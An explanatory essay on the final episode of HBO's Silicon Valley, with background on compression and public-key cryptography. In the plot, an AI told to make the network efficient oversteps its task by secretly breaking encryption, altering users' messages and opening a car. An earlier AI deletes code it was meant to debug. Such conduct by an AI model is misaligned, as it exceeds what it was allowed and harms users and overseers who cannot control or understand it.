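# The Silicon Valley finale: failing a launch on purpose to hide a dangerous AI capability

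## The series, the company and the ideas the story depends on

"Exit Event" is the final episode of *Silicon Valley*, an American comedy series that ran on HBO for six seasons and 53 episodes between April 2014 and December 2019. In the episode, the founders of a start-up discover that the AI inside their network has learned to break encryption, and they ruin their own launch so that nobody will try to copy the AI. Mike Judge, John Altschuler and Dave Krinsky created the series as a parody of the technology industry in northern California. Judge had worked in that industry in 1987, as a programmer at a graphics company. He disliked the company's culture and left in under three months.

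Richard Hendricks (Thomas Middleditch), an anxious programmer, founds the start-up Pied Piper on a compression algorithm he wrote in his spare time, and is its chief executive for most of the series. Bertram Gilfoyle (Martin Starr), a deadpan network engineer, writes the AI he calls Son of Anton. Dinesh Chugtai (Kumail Nanjiani) programs alongside Gilfoyle and feuds with him constantly. Jared Dunn (Zach Woods) leaves a good job at Hooli, the series' fictional technology giant, to handle the business side. The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley's final season puts Pied Piper at the top* calls him the moral center of the company. Monica Hall (Amanda Crew) joins Pied Piper from the venture capital firm that invests in it, and later becomes its chief financial officer.

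### What Pied Piper sells

Pied Piper's first product is data compression, which Smith (2015), in *HBO’s ‘Silicon Valley’*, describes as a way of encoding video, audio or text so that files take up less room and travel more efficiently. For example, computers commonly use eight binary digits, or bits, for each character, so the word "small" takes 40 bits. Quanta Magazine's *Data Compression Drives the Internet. Here’s How It Works* (2023) gives a shorter code in which L becomes 1, S becomes 01, A becomes 000 and M becomes 001. "Small" is then 0100100011, which is ten bits. The receiver needs the table of codes but doesn't need gaps between letters, because no letter's code is the start of another's.

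Compression can shrink a file by giving frequent characters short codes and rare characters long ones. In the early 1950s David Huffman, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a better way of assigning the codes than his professor had. Nearly every lossless method, meaning one that restores the original exactly, still uses it in some form. Lossy methods discard detail, as Netflix does when it sends a coarser picture to a small screen. A lossless method can shrink predictable data more than unpredictable data, because a file of random digits has no pattern to exploit.

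Richard's lossless compression algorithm far outperforms any real one, but the show's makers tried to keep it plausible. According to Museum of the Moving Image's *Data Compression in Silicon Valley*, engineer friends had told them that somebody could still come up with a game-changing algorithm, and the production asked the Stanford professor Tsachy Weissman to propose a theoretical one. Vinith Misra, Weissman's doctoral student, created the fictional algorithm. Misra told Smith that the most widely used compression scheme dated from the late 1970s and that no breakthroughs had followed. Jonathan Dotan, a co-producer, pitched Pied Piper to real venture capitalists to see whether they would invest.

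In the fourth season Richard changes the product. He wants to use the spare computing power in people's phones to build a new internet with "no firewalls, no tolls, no government regulation, no spying" (quoted in Perry, *HBO's 'Silicon Valley' Joins The Push For A Decentralized Web*). The result is PiperNet. Compression still matters because phones have little storage and slow connections. Engineers would call the idea a decentralized web, as Perry explains in *Where is HBO Silicon Valley's Real Pied Piper?*, because it replaces the way people publish and fetch pages but leaves the underlying internet alone. Executives of MaidSafe, a Scottish company working on such a system, advised the writers. For the fifth season the series also drew on Blockstack, an American start-up with a similar aim, as Wieczner reported in *Meet the Blockchain Startup That Inspired HBO's 'Silicon Valley' Season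 5* (2018).

On the ordinary web, a site is stored on servers, which are computers its owner runs or rents, and a visitor's phone requests each page from them. A peer-to-peer network has no servers. Its files are stored on the devices of whichever users are online, so it needs a rule for which device holds which file. Educated Guesswork's *Challenges in Building a Decentralized Web* explains a simple version. Every device gets a random number, and every file gets an address from the same range of numbers. The numbers are arranged in a circle, and each file is stored on the first device at or after its address. To fetch a file, a phone sends a request that passes from device to device, getting closer to the address each time, until it reaches the one holding the file. Because owners switch their phones off, the network has to keep several copies of each file. A large and popular file would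 overload one person's connection, so the network splits it into pieces and stores them on different devices.

The series shows an example of this before PiperNet exists. In the ninth episode of season four of HBO's *Silicon Valley*, Richard needs somewhere to store an insurance company's data, so he sneaks Pied Piper's code into the app for a Hooli conference to spread the data across the visitors' phones.

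PiperNet's trouble in the last season is the realistic part of the plot, because speed is the hard part of running a web on a peer-to-peer network. An ordinary secure connection needs three round trips between phone and server before any of the page arrives, which can take up to 600 milliseconds. A peer-to-peer network must first find the right device, then make at least two more round trips to get past home routers and firewalls and set up encryption. Even Google's light home page consists of 36 files, and a network that scatters them across strangers' phones has to repeat much of that work many times. Educated Guesswork calls matching the web's loading times on a large peer-to-peer network "a mostly unsolved problem".

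### What encryption protects

A network of this kind depends on encryption even more than the ordinary web does. A newspaper or a bank can set its own server to refuse a stranger's request, but it can't control a stranger's phone, which may belong to the person it wants to keep out. The usual solution is to encrypt private data before storing them, so that the phone's owner holds only ciphertext, a scrambled version that is unreadable without the key.

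A key is a long number that controls the scrambling. Two people who share a key can write to each other in private, but they first have to exchange it without anyone else seeing it. Public-key cryptography removes that difficulty by giving each person two matching keys. The owner publishes one for anyone to use and keeps the other secret on their own device. A public key works like a supply of open padlocks that anyone can snap shut on a box but only the owner can unlock. Browsers use this method to agree on a new shared key at the start of a visit, then encrypt the rest of the visit with that key because shared-key encryption is faster.

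The same pair of keys can also be used for signatures. The owner signs a document with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. In a peer-to-peer network, this allows a phone to reject a forged page no matter which device sent it. Encryption therefore keeps messages secret and lets recipients confirm who sent them. Payments and software updates depend on confirming the sender as much as on secrecy.

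Public-key cryptography works only because a device can compute a public key from its secret key instantly, while working out the secret key from the public one is extremely hard. In several widely used systems, doing so means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which involves finding an unknown exponent. Anyone with a fast way to solve it could read other people's messages and sign in their names without stealing their keys.

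### From Congress to RussFest

The sixth season opens with Richard in front of a Senate committee. As Morrow recounts in *‘Silicon Valley,’ Season 6, Episode 1*, Richard sets Pied Piper apart from Facebook, Google and Amazon and promises an internet with no surveillance, where nobody will exploit people's data for profit. The promise makes the ending ironic, because the network he goes on to build threatens everybody's privacy.

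The promise was doubtful even without the AI. Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, is right that on a decentralized web nobody could follow a site's readers from a single point, so large companies would lose that overview on PiperNet. But a phone that fetches a file from another phone has to identify the file, and Educated Guesswork notes that many strangers would then each see a little of what a user reads. Some could even arrange to hold particular files to record who requests them.

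In the story, the promise fails within hours. Colin, whose online game runs on Pied Piper's technology, tells Richard that he records what players say into their headsets. Richard wants to throw him off the platform, but Monica stops him because the company needs the game's income to survive. Richard then combines his compression technology with an AI that Gilfoyle has been training on the company's network. He first uses the combination for surveillance, feeding it Colin's own recorded conversations to produce a chart of Colin's misdeeds for blackmail. Colin is delighted and shows the chart to his investors as a marvelous data-mining product.

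The pairing returns in "RussFest", the sixth of the season's seven episodes. Russ Hanneman, a loud billionaire and former investor in Pied Piper, is holding a music festival in the Nevada desert that PiperNet has to run entirely. Visitors will pay for food, water and toilets through their phones, and the network will project a giant hologram of Russ. Richard hopes a success will seal a contract to put PiperNet on AT&T's phones and network. AT&T, which in real life owned HBO's parent company at the time, drops out almost at once. Richard hides this from his staff and keeps them working around the clock. Gilfoyle gives some of the work to Son of Anton, which orders 4,000 pounds of meat for lunch and deletes code it was meant to debug. Richard then bans it from further work.

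At the festival the network grows less stable as more visitors join. AT&T's new partnership with YaoNet, a rival that has copied PiperNet, becomes public, and Pied Piper's other employees walk out over Richard's lie. The founders suspect sabotage because they have seen signs of YaoNet at the festival, but Laurie Bream, who runs YaoNet, tells Richard that there has been none. According to The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley takes a late series gamble* (2019), she explains that his algorithm cannot cope with large numbers of users. Her own copy has the same defect. Book and Film Globe's *Uncanny Valley* explains "doesn't scale" as meaning that the technology falls apart when a massive number of people join. Until then Pied Piper's setbacks in the series had come mostly from lawsuits, money and rivals, but this time the invention itself is at fault.

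Richard shuts himself in a bathroom and turns to the AI that he banned. Reviewers differ slightly on what he does there. According to The A.V. Club, he reverse-engineers Son of Anton to extend his own code, working by mistake from a version that Dinesh had altered. In *AI can get you hamburgers, thousands of them if you’re not careful*, Morrow writes that Richard asks the AI to fix the problem and gives it complete access to the network. In both accounts, Son of Anton is now running in a live system that nobody can control centrally. Gilfoyle is appalled, and Dinesh compares it to having a robot change a tire while the car is on the freeway.

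At first it looks like a disaster, as drones dive at the crowd, equipment fails across the site and the power goes out. Then the power comes back, and PiperNet runs at 160 percent of capacity and climbing. The hologram grows until, according to Eggplante's *Silicon Valley 6.6*, the AT&T executive can see it from his plane, and AT&T resumes negotiations. By the start of the last episode, according to The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley goes big and goes home*, the deal is settled and PiperNet is days away from reaching hundreds of millions of people.

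None of the founders knows why the repaired network works. Gilfoyle gave the reason earlier, when he explained the deleted code: an artificial neural network is "sort of a black box". Its behavior comes from a huge quantity of numbers adjusted during training, and no line in it gives the reason for one action over another. The repaired network also combines Richard's algorithm with Gilfoyle's AI and Dinesh's changes to that AI, so no single person wrote all of it. The founders can't remove the AI if they come to distrust it, because without it PiperNet fails as soon as a crowd arrives, as it did at the festival.

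### Terms for handling a dangerous discovery

The founders are about to face what people who work on security and risky research call a dual-use discovery, a finding that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The Haber-Bosch process, for example, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, gave farmers cheap fertilizer and gave Germany the raw material for explosives in the First World War.

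Capability withholding means choosing not to release or reveal a system's ability because it could cause harm. Suppose a company finds that its photo software can identify any stranger in a snapshot, and removes that function before selling the software. The company is withholding a capability whether or not it announces the decision, but announcing it would let competitors know that the function is possible.

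Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. He privately told the makers of the affected software, and they released their fixes together that July, before he presented the flaw at a conference in August. The practice depends on there being a fix and someone who can install it.

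Staged release means releasing a system in steps, by size or by group of users, while watching for harm. For example, an app developer can send an update to one user in a hundred and read the crash reports before sending it to the rest. RussFest, with about 20,000 visitors, is something like an unplanned first stage for PiperNet. The AT&T launch would then expand the network to at least ten thousand times as many people in one step.

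## What happens in "Exit Event", step by step

The launch on AT&T's network goes ahead, but the founders make sure it fails. "Exit Event", which Alec Berg wrote and directed, reveals the failure before the reason for it. The episode opens ten years after the launch, with a documentary crew interviewing the people who ran Pied Piper. They start optimistically, then mention an "unfortunate event" that ended the company. Laurie Bream, who ran the rival YaoNet, gives her interview from prison. The rest of the episode alternates between these interviews and the days around the launch. Paste's *The Silicon Valley Series Finale Fittingly Rewards Failure as Success* points out that the interviews give away part of the outcome early, because the world in them hasn't ended.

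Berg plays the interviewer, who has heard only the public version of events. In Entertainment Weekly's *Silicon Valley boss on cliffhanger series finale, who popped up* (2019), Berg explains that the characters have a public story and a private one, and that the writers liked the idea of a documentary maker who didn't know the full story. Viewers see what the founders did and hear what they have been telling people for ten years.

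### The missing period

At the company's celebration, Monica gives Richard a framed screenshot of his text telling her that the AT&T deal was settled. Richard had ended the message with four periods, but the picture shows three. According to The A.V. Club, the periods were his joke about how perfect everything was, and Monica chose the gift because he is one of the few people who would enjoy a blown-up photo of a text. Show Snob's *Silicon Valley series finale recap* (2020) gives the same numbers and notes that the average person might not have caught the difference.

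Richard's message to Monica contained an ellipsis with four periods, but it arrived with three. PiperNet's compression looks for data it can leave out, and a reader loses nothing without the fourth period. But Richard's phone had encrypted the message before sending it, so the network received only ciphertext, in which no periods are visible. If the network had blindly cut out part of the ciphertext, Monica would have received gibberish or an error. Since she received Richard's words with only a period missing, the network must have decrypted the message, removed the period and encrypted it again.

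Richard spends the night working out how this could have happened. The A.V. Club compares his frantic scrawling to that of the mathematician John Nash. In the morning he tells Gilfoyle, Dinesh, Jared and Monica. Jared can't tell whether the news is good or bad and asks how he should feel, and Gilfoyle recommends "abject terror".

The Federalist's *In ‘Silicon Valley’ Finale Season, Pied Piper Succeeds All Too Well* (2019) quotes much of Gilfoyle's explanation. The AI and the compression are improving each other. "The network is doing exactly what we told it to do," Gilfoyle says. The founders told the AI to make the network more efficient, and nobody told it to attack encryption. But encrypted data are as hard to shrink as random digits, so a way around the encryption helped the AI do what they had asked.

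The script also describes the discovery in mathematical terms. In a line quoted in Computational Complexity's *Silicon Valley Ethics* (2020), the AI has "developed a general solution to discrete log in polynomial time". This means it can efficiently solve the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty protects many secret keys.

Gilfoyle then shows the others what this means by breaking into Dinesh's car. A modern car that accepts commands by radio or over the internet uses cryptography to check that an unlock command comes from the owner's key or phone. Pied Piper had no part in designing that check, so the break-in shows that the danger extends well beyond the company's own text messages. Jared and Monica, who aren't programmers, can follow the demonstration without mathematics.

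Gilfoyle says that electrical grids, financial institutions and the launch codes for every nuclear weapon are also exposed. He expects the danger to grow because, once PiperNet launches, the AI "will keep learning to break more and more sophisticated" protections. He concludes that "pure violence will become the only basis of power." He seems to mean that money, property and government orders depend on records and messages people can trust, and that if anyone could read or forge them, force would be the only source of power left.

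Reviewers understand the threat slightly differently. Eggplante sees PiperNet as a tool that people would misuse, because it would make secrets of every kind accessible to anyone. Book and Film Globe describes the technology itself hacking self-driving cars, getting into power grids and stealing nuclear codes. Rowles (2019), in *'Silicon Valley' Is Over. This Is How It Ended*, includes both versions, saying that anyone who wanted the nuclear codes could get them and that the combined system would be the equivalent of Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Gilfoyle's statement that all these things "will be exposed" fits either reading.

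### Why the founders don't simply cancel

The launch is days away, and the easiest course is to let it happen. The deal would make the founders rich. Eggplante describes Richard as torn over whether to take the money and leave someone else to deal with the technology.

Richard wants to repair the network, saying "we just need to fix it." He refuses to call it a monster. To him it is the greatest network anyone has built, it works, and the company is "inches away from the finish line". Gilfoyle answers that there is no separate fault to fix: "Everything that makes it successful is exactly what makes it dangerous." The AI learned to get through encryption from the same optimization that rescued PiperNet at RussFest. The network can't run without the AI, and leaving it in would mean trusting it to stop learning something that helps it do its job. Gilfoyle concludes that they "built a monster"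 and "need to kill it."

During the argument, Richard brings up J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the building of the first atomic bombs and later spoke of his regrets. The comparison turns the discussion to how responsible inventors are for what their inventions do. According to The Federalist, PiperNet does what its founders designed it to do, but in a destructive way.

The discussion also includes an objection about lost benefits, but it doesn't change the decision. PiperNet was going to bring the internet to underserved communities, refugees, and students in the "homework gap", who fall behind because they can't get online at home. It was also going to help with genomic research, the study of complete sets of DNA, which produces huge files that better compression would make easier to store and share. Computational Complexity quotes the line "Pied Piper can help scientists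 cure cancer." If the founders kill the network, all of these people lose something without ever knowing it.

Cancelling the launch would keep PiperNet off the public's phones and be far less humiliating than a disaster. The script gives one reason against it, which is that if the company cancels the network or shuts it down, others "will try to copy or reverse engineer everything that we've built". Reverse engineering means studying a product to work out how it was made.

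Earlier events in the season make this fear understandable. YaoNet had already copied PiperNet once, including its defect, and RussFest had since shown publicly that the defect could be fixed. If Pied Piper now withdrew without explanation, its rivals would have strong reason to look for the fix. Anyone who found it the same way might end up with the same AI.

The founders therefore decide to make people believe the solution never worked. One of them says, "Our launch has to fail, publicly and spectacularly." According to Book and Film Globe, the failure has to be big enough to discourage anyone from following the same path. Morrow, in *‘Silicon Valley’ cracks its last jokes*, adds that it is also meant to keep anyone from figuring out what Pied Piper has done. The founders can't explain themselves even afterward, because that would reveal that an AI had broken encryption and roughly how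 it came to do so.

Richard is slow to accept this. He looks at the company's billboard and screams an obscenity in the style of Gavin Belson, the former head of Hooli and his enemy for most of the series. All five eventually agree. Jared sums up the plan as "We have to shit ourselves to death." The synopsis in HBO Max's *Exit Event* (2019) calls the scheme "the biggest bait-and-switch that Silicon Valley has ever seen".

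### Dinesh has himself locked out

Dinesh accepts that the launch has to fail but asks the others to keep him away from it. He stands to make a great deal of money if PiperNet succeeds, and he doesn't trust himself to give it up. He calls himself "greedy and unreliable" and warns them, "I will sabotage your sabotage." He wants them to revoke his permissions on the company's systems and delete his company email account. He says that later he may beg and will lie, though he can't bribe anyone because he has no money. Jared calls this "the most courageous act of cowardice I have ever seen."

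Economists and philosophers call this precommitment, in which a person who expects to choose badly later removes the choice in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast before they sail past the Sirens and tells them to ignore any order to untie him. Dinesh likewise gives up his access and asks his friends not to listen if he tries to change their minds.

Gilfoyle prepares the sabotage by replacing the working code with a faulty version he has written. MEAWW's *'Silicon Valley' Season 6 finale sees folkloric ending* reports that PiperNet was meant to produce noise at launch that would disrupt internet and GPS signals, making every network in the vicinity malfunction. Unlike a slow or broken app, which would annoy only the people who had installed it, a failure on this scale would also affect people who had never heard of PiperNet, and the press could hardly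 overlook it.

Only the five of them know the fault is deliberate. Pied Piper's other employees are still working toward a successful launch, and nobody has told them to leave the code alone.

### The sabotage fails, then succeeds

The launch takes place at Salesforce Tower, the tallest building in San Francisco. Richard has to present the crowd with a network he expects to destroy within minutes. He tells them that the dream of their internet will soon be over, and only his friends can catch the second meaning.

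Back at headquarters, the staff on duty notice that something is wrong with the code. Just before the launch, Gabe, a programmer whom Dinesh hates, restores the original, dangerous version, thinking he is correcting a mistake.

Gabe gives Dinesh a thumb drive containing the faulty code, and Dinesh realizes what has happened. He now wants to stop PiperNet, but as a precaution he had given up the permissions he would need to undo Gabe's change. TV Insider's *‘Silicon Valley’ Series Finale* reports that the others are skeptical when he tells them that workers have switched the code back. He had told them to disregard whatever he said, and they would expect a story like this from him if he wanted to interfere. The team double-checks, passes messages along and swears at one another as time runs out.

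Dinesh, who had asked his friends to keep him away from the sabotage, has to deliver the code in person. He runs up the stairs to the top of the building, Gilfoyle restores his access at the last minute, and Dinesh loads the faulty version.

Even then the plan doesn't work as Gilfoyle designed it. The noise fails to disrupt the signals, and the launch seems about to succeed after all. At one point during the day somebody asks in disbelief whether they have "failed at failing". But the attempt to jam the signals also produces a very high-pitched tone. Humans can't hear it and neither can dogs, but rats can. (Human hearing stops at about 20,000 vibrations a second, a dog's at about 45,000 and a rat's at about 80,000, so tones of this kind do exist.)

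The tone brings the rats out. Thousands swarm into the launch event, and more pour into the streets wherever people are using the app, in Seattle and other major cities across the country.

The scene acts out part of the German legend behind the company's name, Pied Piper. In the legend, the town of Hamelin hires a piper who lures its rats away with his music. When the townspeople refuse to pay him, he leads away their children. Paste notes that the episode includes the rats but not the children.

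The rats cause the public failure that the jammed signals were supposed to cause. It is disgusting, and to everyone outside the group it looks like incompetence. Talk-show host Conan O'Brien jokes about it in his opening monologue, and Jim Cramer, host of the television investment program *Mad Money*, tells his viewers to sell the stock. Both men play themselves. Pied Piper loses the AT&T deal and dissolves, and the founders dismantle its technology. The five open several bottles of tequila and watch workers take down the company's billboard.

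The founders can't defend themselves against the jokes without undoing what they have done. In *Powering Down*, Hunt (2019) quotes Berg describing their position as "acting like you're a pariah while secretly knowing the truth".

### Ten years later

The documentary crew also interviews technology journalists and executives who appear as themselves, including Kara Swisher, Emily Chang and Dick Costolo, a former chief executive of Twitter. The official story is that Pied Piper launched a bad product and filled the streets with rats. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, is the only participant who suspects there is more to it. He says "something doesn't add up," because Pied Piper had seemed so likely to work.

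Richard has become the Gavin Belson Professor of Ethics in Technology at Stanford University, a post named after his old enemy. He owes the job to his friend Nelson Bighetti, known as Big Head, a genial, dim programmer who has risen through the series without apparent effort and is now Stanford's president.

Dinesh and Gilfoyle, who helped hide an AI that could break encryption, run a cybersecurity firm together called Newell Road Strategic Technologies. They live next door to each other and still trade insults. John, who used to look after Pied Piper's data center, works with Gilfoyle at the firm. Jared cares for old people in a nursing home and is touched even by a herpes outbreak among the residents.

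Monica has moved to Washington. She gives an innocuous account of her job in her interview, but Berg told Entertainment Weekly that she works at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. Morrow asks whether this means the technology survived. Monica knows better than almost anyone that such technology is possible, and she now works for an organization that would badly want it.

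Gavin Belson has co-written 37 romance novels with a partner he constantly bickers with. Russ Hanneman lost most of his money on PiperNet and made it back by investing in hair transplants. The episode never explains Laurie's crime.

Jian-Yang, who once lived with the founders, appears to have died. The crew travels to Asia on a rumor that Erlich Bachman is living there. Erlich owned the house where Pied Piper began, and he disappeared from the series after its fourth season. The crew instead finds Jian-Yang, who faked his own death and has taken over Erlich's name and fortune. The episode leaves open whether he killed Erlich. A week after the finale, HBO released a separate half-hour version of the documentary with more of the interviews.

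The five founders and Big Head also go back to the house, where a family now lives. They point out the places they damaged and play "Always Blue" at the old dining table, a game they used to play there with a ball that changes color when thrown. A college-aged resident pitches them her own start-up idea. When they offer themselves as a cautionary tale, she asks whether Pied Piper was "like a social media company". She has never heard of it, although its disaster ten years earlier was meant to scare off imitators like her. Rowles calls this the sweetest irony of the ending, since the five don't even get the infamy they think they deserve.

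Near the end, the filmmaker asks Richard whether he feels bad that he never got to make the world a better place. "I think we did okay," Richard answers. He then admits that he kept a thumb drive with the only surviving copy of the code, which is the working version and not the one that brought out the rats. He offers to show it to the crew and goes to his office desk to get it, but the drive isn't there, and he is still looking for it when the series ends.

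## Could a network that compresses data learn to break encryption?

The founders ruin their launch because of one mathematical claim, that the AI has "developed a general solution to discrete log in polynomial time". The discrete logarithm problem is real, and the story's link between compression and codebreaking is more plausible than it sounds. But the script never explains how an AI that makes a network more efficient could have found such a solution.

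### The problem in small numbers

Arithmetic modulo 23 keeps only the remainder after division by 23. For example, 5 squared is 25, which leaves 2, and 5 cubed is 125, which leaves 10. Finding a discrete logarithm means working backward from the remainder to the exponent, such as finding which power of 5 leaves 8. In general, the solver knows g, p and the value of g^x modulo p, and has to find x.

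In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if someone overhears everything they send. Suppose Richard and Monica agree openly to use p = 23 and g = 5.

1. Richard picks a secret number, 6, and sends Monica 5^6 modulo 23, which is 8.
2. Monica picks a secret number, 15, and sends Richard 5^15 modulo 23, which is 19.
3. Richard raises Monica's 19 to the power 6, modulo 23, and gets 2.
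4. Monica raises Richard's 8 to the power 15, modulo 23, and also gets 2.

Both have calculated 5 to the power 6 × 15, so their answers match. Their shared key is 2, and neither of them sent it.

An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. Working modulo 23, she can list the powers of 5 in order: 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8. The sixth is the number Richard sent, so his secret is 6. She then raises 19 to the power 6, as he did, and gets the key without needing Monica's secret.

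Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Richard and Monica could still compute their powers quickly, because repeated squaring jumps from 5^2 to 5^4 to 5^8 and so on. A 256-bit exponent takes at most about 500 multiplications. The eavesdropper, going through the powers one by one, might have to try 2^256 of them.

### How strong is P-256?

Many newer systems use points on an elliptic curve instead of powers. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2, again keeping only remainders, this time modulo 17. To combine any two points into another, you draw a line through them, find where else it meets the curve, and reflect that point across the horizontal axis. The solutions don't form a smooth curve when you keep only remainders, but the same formulas work.

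Adding the point G = (5, 1) to itself gives (6, 3), and adding G again gives (10, 6). The secret key is the number of copies of G, and the public key is the point they add up to. Someone who sees only (10, 6) has to work out that it is three copies. That is easy here because the curve has only 19 points, but P-256, a curve that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000, has about 2^256.

An attacker can find the secret much faster than by trying every possibility. In the example with 23, the eavesdropper first stores the values of 5⁰ to 5⁴, which are 1, 5, 2, 10 and 4. She then multiplies Richard's 8 by 15, which cancels five factors of 5, and gets 5. In her table, 5 is the value of 5¹, so Richard's secret is 5 + 1 = 6. For N possible secrets, this method needs a table of about √N entries and about √N multiplications.

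The square root of 2^256 is 2^128, and no computer could store a table that long. In the 1970s, John Pollard found a method that takes about as many steps but uses almost no memory. It hops around the curve in a random-looking way, adding copies of G and of the public key and counting how many of each it has added. After about 2^128 hops, it will probably land on a point it has already visited, for the same reason that two people in a class often share a birthday. The attacker then has two different sums for the same point, which give an equation whose only unknown is the secret key.

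2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines, each taking a trillion steps a second, would need roughly ten billion years to take that many steps. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, writes that an attack on 128 bits of security would take enough energy to boil all the water on Earth.

In 1997 Victor Shoup proved that an attacker who uses only the rule for adding points can't succeed in far fewer steps than the square root of the number of points on the curve. A faster attack has to exploit something special about the numbers or the curve. Attackers have such a shortcut for numbers modulo a prime, which is why ordinary Diffie–Hellman needs a 3,072-bit prime to match the strength of a 256-bit curve. Nobody has published such a shortcut for a curve of P-256's type and size.

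An unpublished attack may exist. In December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but didn't name any algorithm. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the list of systems the NSA had told operators to search for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list, because the agency's earlier guidance already called for larger keys. Until someone publishes an attack, the best public estimate of the work needed to break a 256-bit curve is 2^128 operations, which may be too high.

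Cook reports a more specific rumor, that a new method reduces the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. P-256 would then have about 85 bits of security instead of 128, and breaking one key would take trillions of times less work. Cook estimates that the energy to break a key might cost around $100 million, although rough calculations range from $10 million to $1 billion.

Even if the rumor is true, that attack is far weaker than what the AI has in "Exit Event". The work it requires would still double with every three bits added to the key, so a 384-bit curve would restore the lost security. The AI's attack runs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. If that power were 3, doubling the key's length would make the attack only eight times slower. It would also slow down honest users by a similar amount, so they could never get far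 ahead of the attacker.

### Quantum computers can already do it in theory

In 1994, Peter Shor found a polynomial-time method for quantum computers. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) say it has long been known that a quantum computer could solve in polynomial time both the elliptic-curve problem and factoring, the problem behind the widely used RSA system.

Shor's algorithm looks for a repeating pattern, in this case in the values of 5^a × 8^b modulo 23, where a and b can be any whole numbers. Since 8 equals 5^6 modulo 23, adding 6 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the result unchanged. A table of the results would therefore repeat at a spacing that contains Richard's secret, 6. An ordinary computer has to find two matching entries. A quantum computer can prepare a combination of all the entries and make them interfere, so that a measurement is likely to give a number related to the spacing.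 A few runs and some ordinary arithmetic then give the secret.

The obstacle is building a large and reliable enough quantum computer. According to the forum discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a Google paper cut the combined size and running time needed to break a 256-bit curve by roughly ten times. The Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh, who also helped with the mathematics on the screens in "Exit Event", co-wrote the paper. But Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that experts still think quantum computers are years away from use outside research laboratories.

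PiperNet runs on phones, which are ordinary computers. They could only simulate a quantum computer, and the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the quantum computer. The AI must therefore have found a polynomial-time method that works on ordinary hardware. No such method is publicly known, but nobody has proved that one is impossible. NCC Group's *cryptopocalypse reference paper* makes the same point about factoring. The episode's discovery is fictional, but it doesn't contradict any known theorem.

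### Why better compression leads to codebreaking

Most possible files can't be compressed much. There are 2^1000 different files of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2^991 files that are at least ten bits shorter. A lossless method needs a different compressed file for each original, so it can shorten fewer than one in 500 of them by ten bits or more. Compression works in practice only because most real files contain patterns.

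A good cipher hides the patterns that compression relies on. Cryptographers design modern ciphers so that nobody without the key can tell the ciphertext from random bits. If a program could reliably shorten ciphertexts, it could tell them from random bits, which no program can reliably shorten. Cryptographers would count that as breaking the cipher, even if the program recovered none of the message.

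A ciphertext only looks random. Suppose someone encrypts a megabyte of text that would normally compress to a quarter of a megabyte. Anyone with the key can decrypt the file, compress the text, and store it with the key, which adds only a few dozen bytes. Reversing these steps restores the exact ciphertext. Someone without the key can't compress the file at all unless they break the encryption, which would save three quarters of the space.

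This makes the story's central idea sound. Once the AI has compressed everything else on PiperNet, the remaining savings are behind the encryption.

A fast way to compute discrete logarithms would also let the AI remove the period from Richard's text message. The AI carries the traffic, so it sees the public values that the two phones exchange at the start. It solves for one phone's secret and computes the shared key, as the eavesdropper did with 8 and 19. With that key, it can edit the message without breaking the cipher that scrambles the text, and recompute the check that the receiving phone uses to detect tampering.

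However, the network has this incentive only if data is encrypted without being compressed first. Programmers normally compress data on the sender's device before encrypting it, while the patterns are still visible. If Richard's phone had done this, the ciphertext would already have been about as small as possible, and breaking the encryption would have gained the network almost nothing. The founders run a compression company, so they should know this. Other companies' apps could still encrypt data without compressing it, which would give the AI a reason to attack their encryption.

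The missing period is inconsistent with Richard's algorithm being lossless. Deleting a period loses information, so the network has edited the message as well as compressing it. The missing period makes a good clue because Monica can see it. If a real network had broken the encryption and then compressed the message losslessly, it would have delivered all four periods, and Richard would have had no reason to suspect anything.

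Compression has also exposed encrypted data in a real attack. In 2012 Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong demonstrated CRIME, which recovers the secret cookie that keeps a user logged in to a website. The attacker makes the victim's browser send requests containing guesses at the cookie. When a guess matches part of the real one, the request contains a repeated string, so it compresses better and the encrypted message is slightly shorter. By watching the lengths, the attacker can work out the cookie character by character. Browser makers responded by turning off that kind of compression. CRIME shows that compression can undermine secrecy without any new mathematics, since the attack doesn't break the cipher or solve a discrete logarithm.

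### Could the AI have found the method?

An AI can have a reason to solve a problem without being able to solve it. A system that learns by optimization makes many small changes and keeps those that improve its score. This method suits compression well, because a slightly better guess at the next letter saves a fraction of a bit, and the savings add up.

A close guess at a discrete logarithm is almost useless. Suppose the eavesdropper guesses that Richard's secret is 5 when it is really 6. She raises 19 to the power 5 and gets 11, from which she learns nothing about the true key, 2. With a real cipher, decrypting a message with a key that is wrong by a single bit produces gibberish. An optimizer's results would not improve until it had a complete method, so it would have nothing to guide it toward one.

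Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali gave a mathematical version of this in the early 1980s. They showed that, in arithmetic modulo a prime, anyone who could guess one particular bit of information about the exponent noticeably better than chance could use those guesses to recover the whole exponent.

An optimizer in PiperNet's position would also have much easier options than breaking encryption. PiperNet's software runs on users' phones, so if it handles their messages, it could read them before the phone encrypts them or copy the keys from memory. Either would explain the missing period without any new number theory. But neither would get Gilfoyle into Dinesh's car, which doesn't run Pied Piper's software, so that scene is the script's best evidence that the AI has found a general method.

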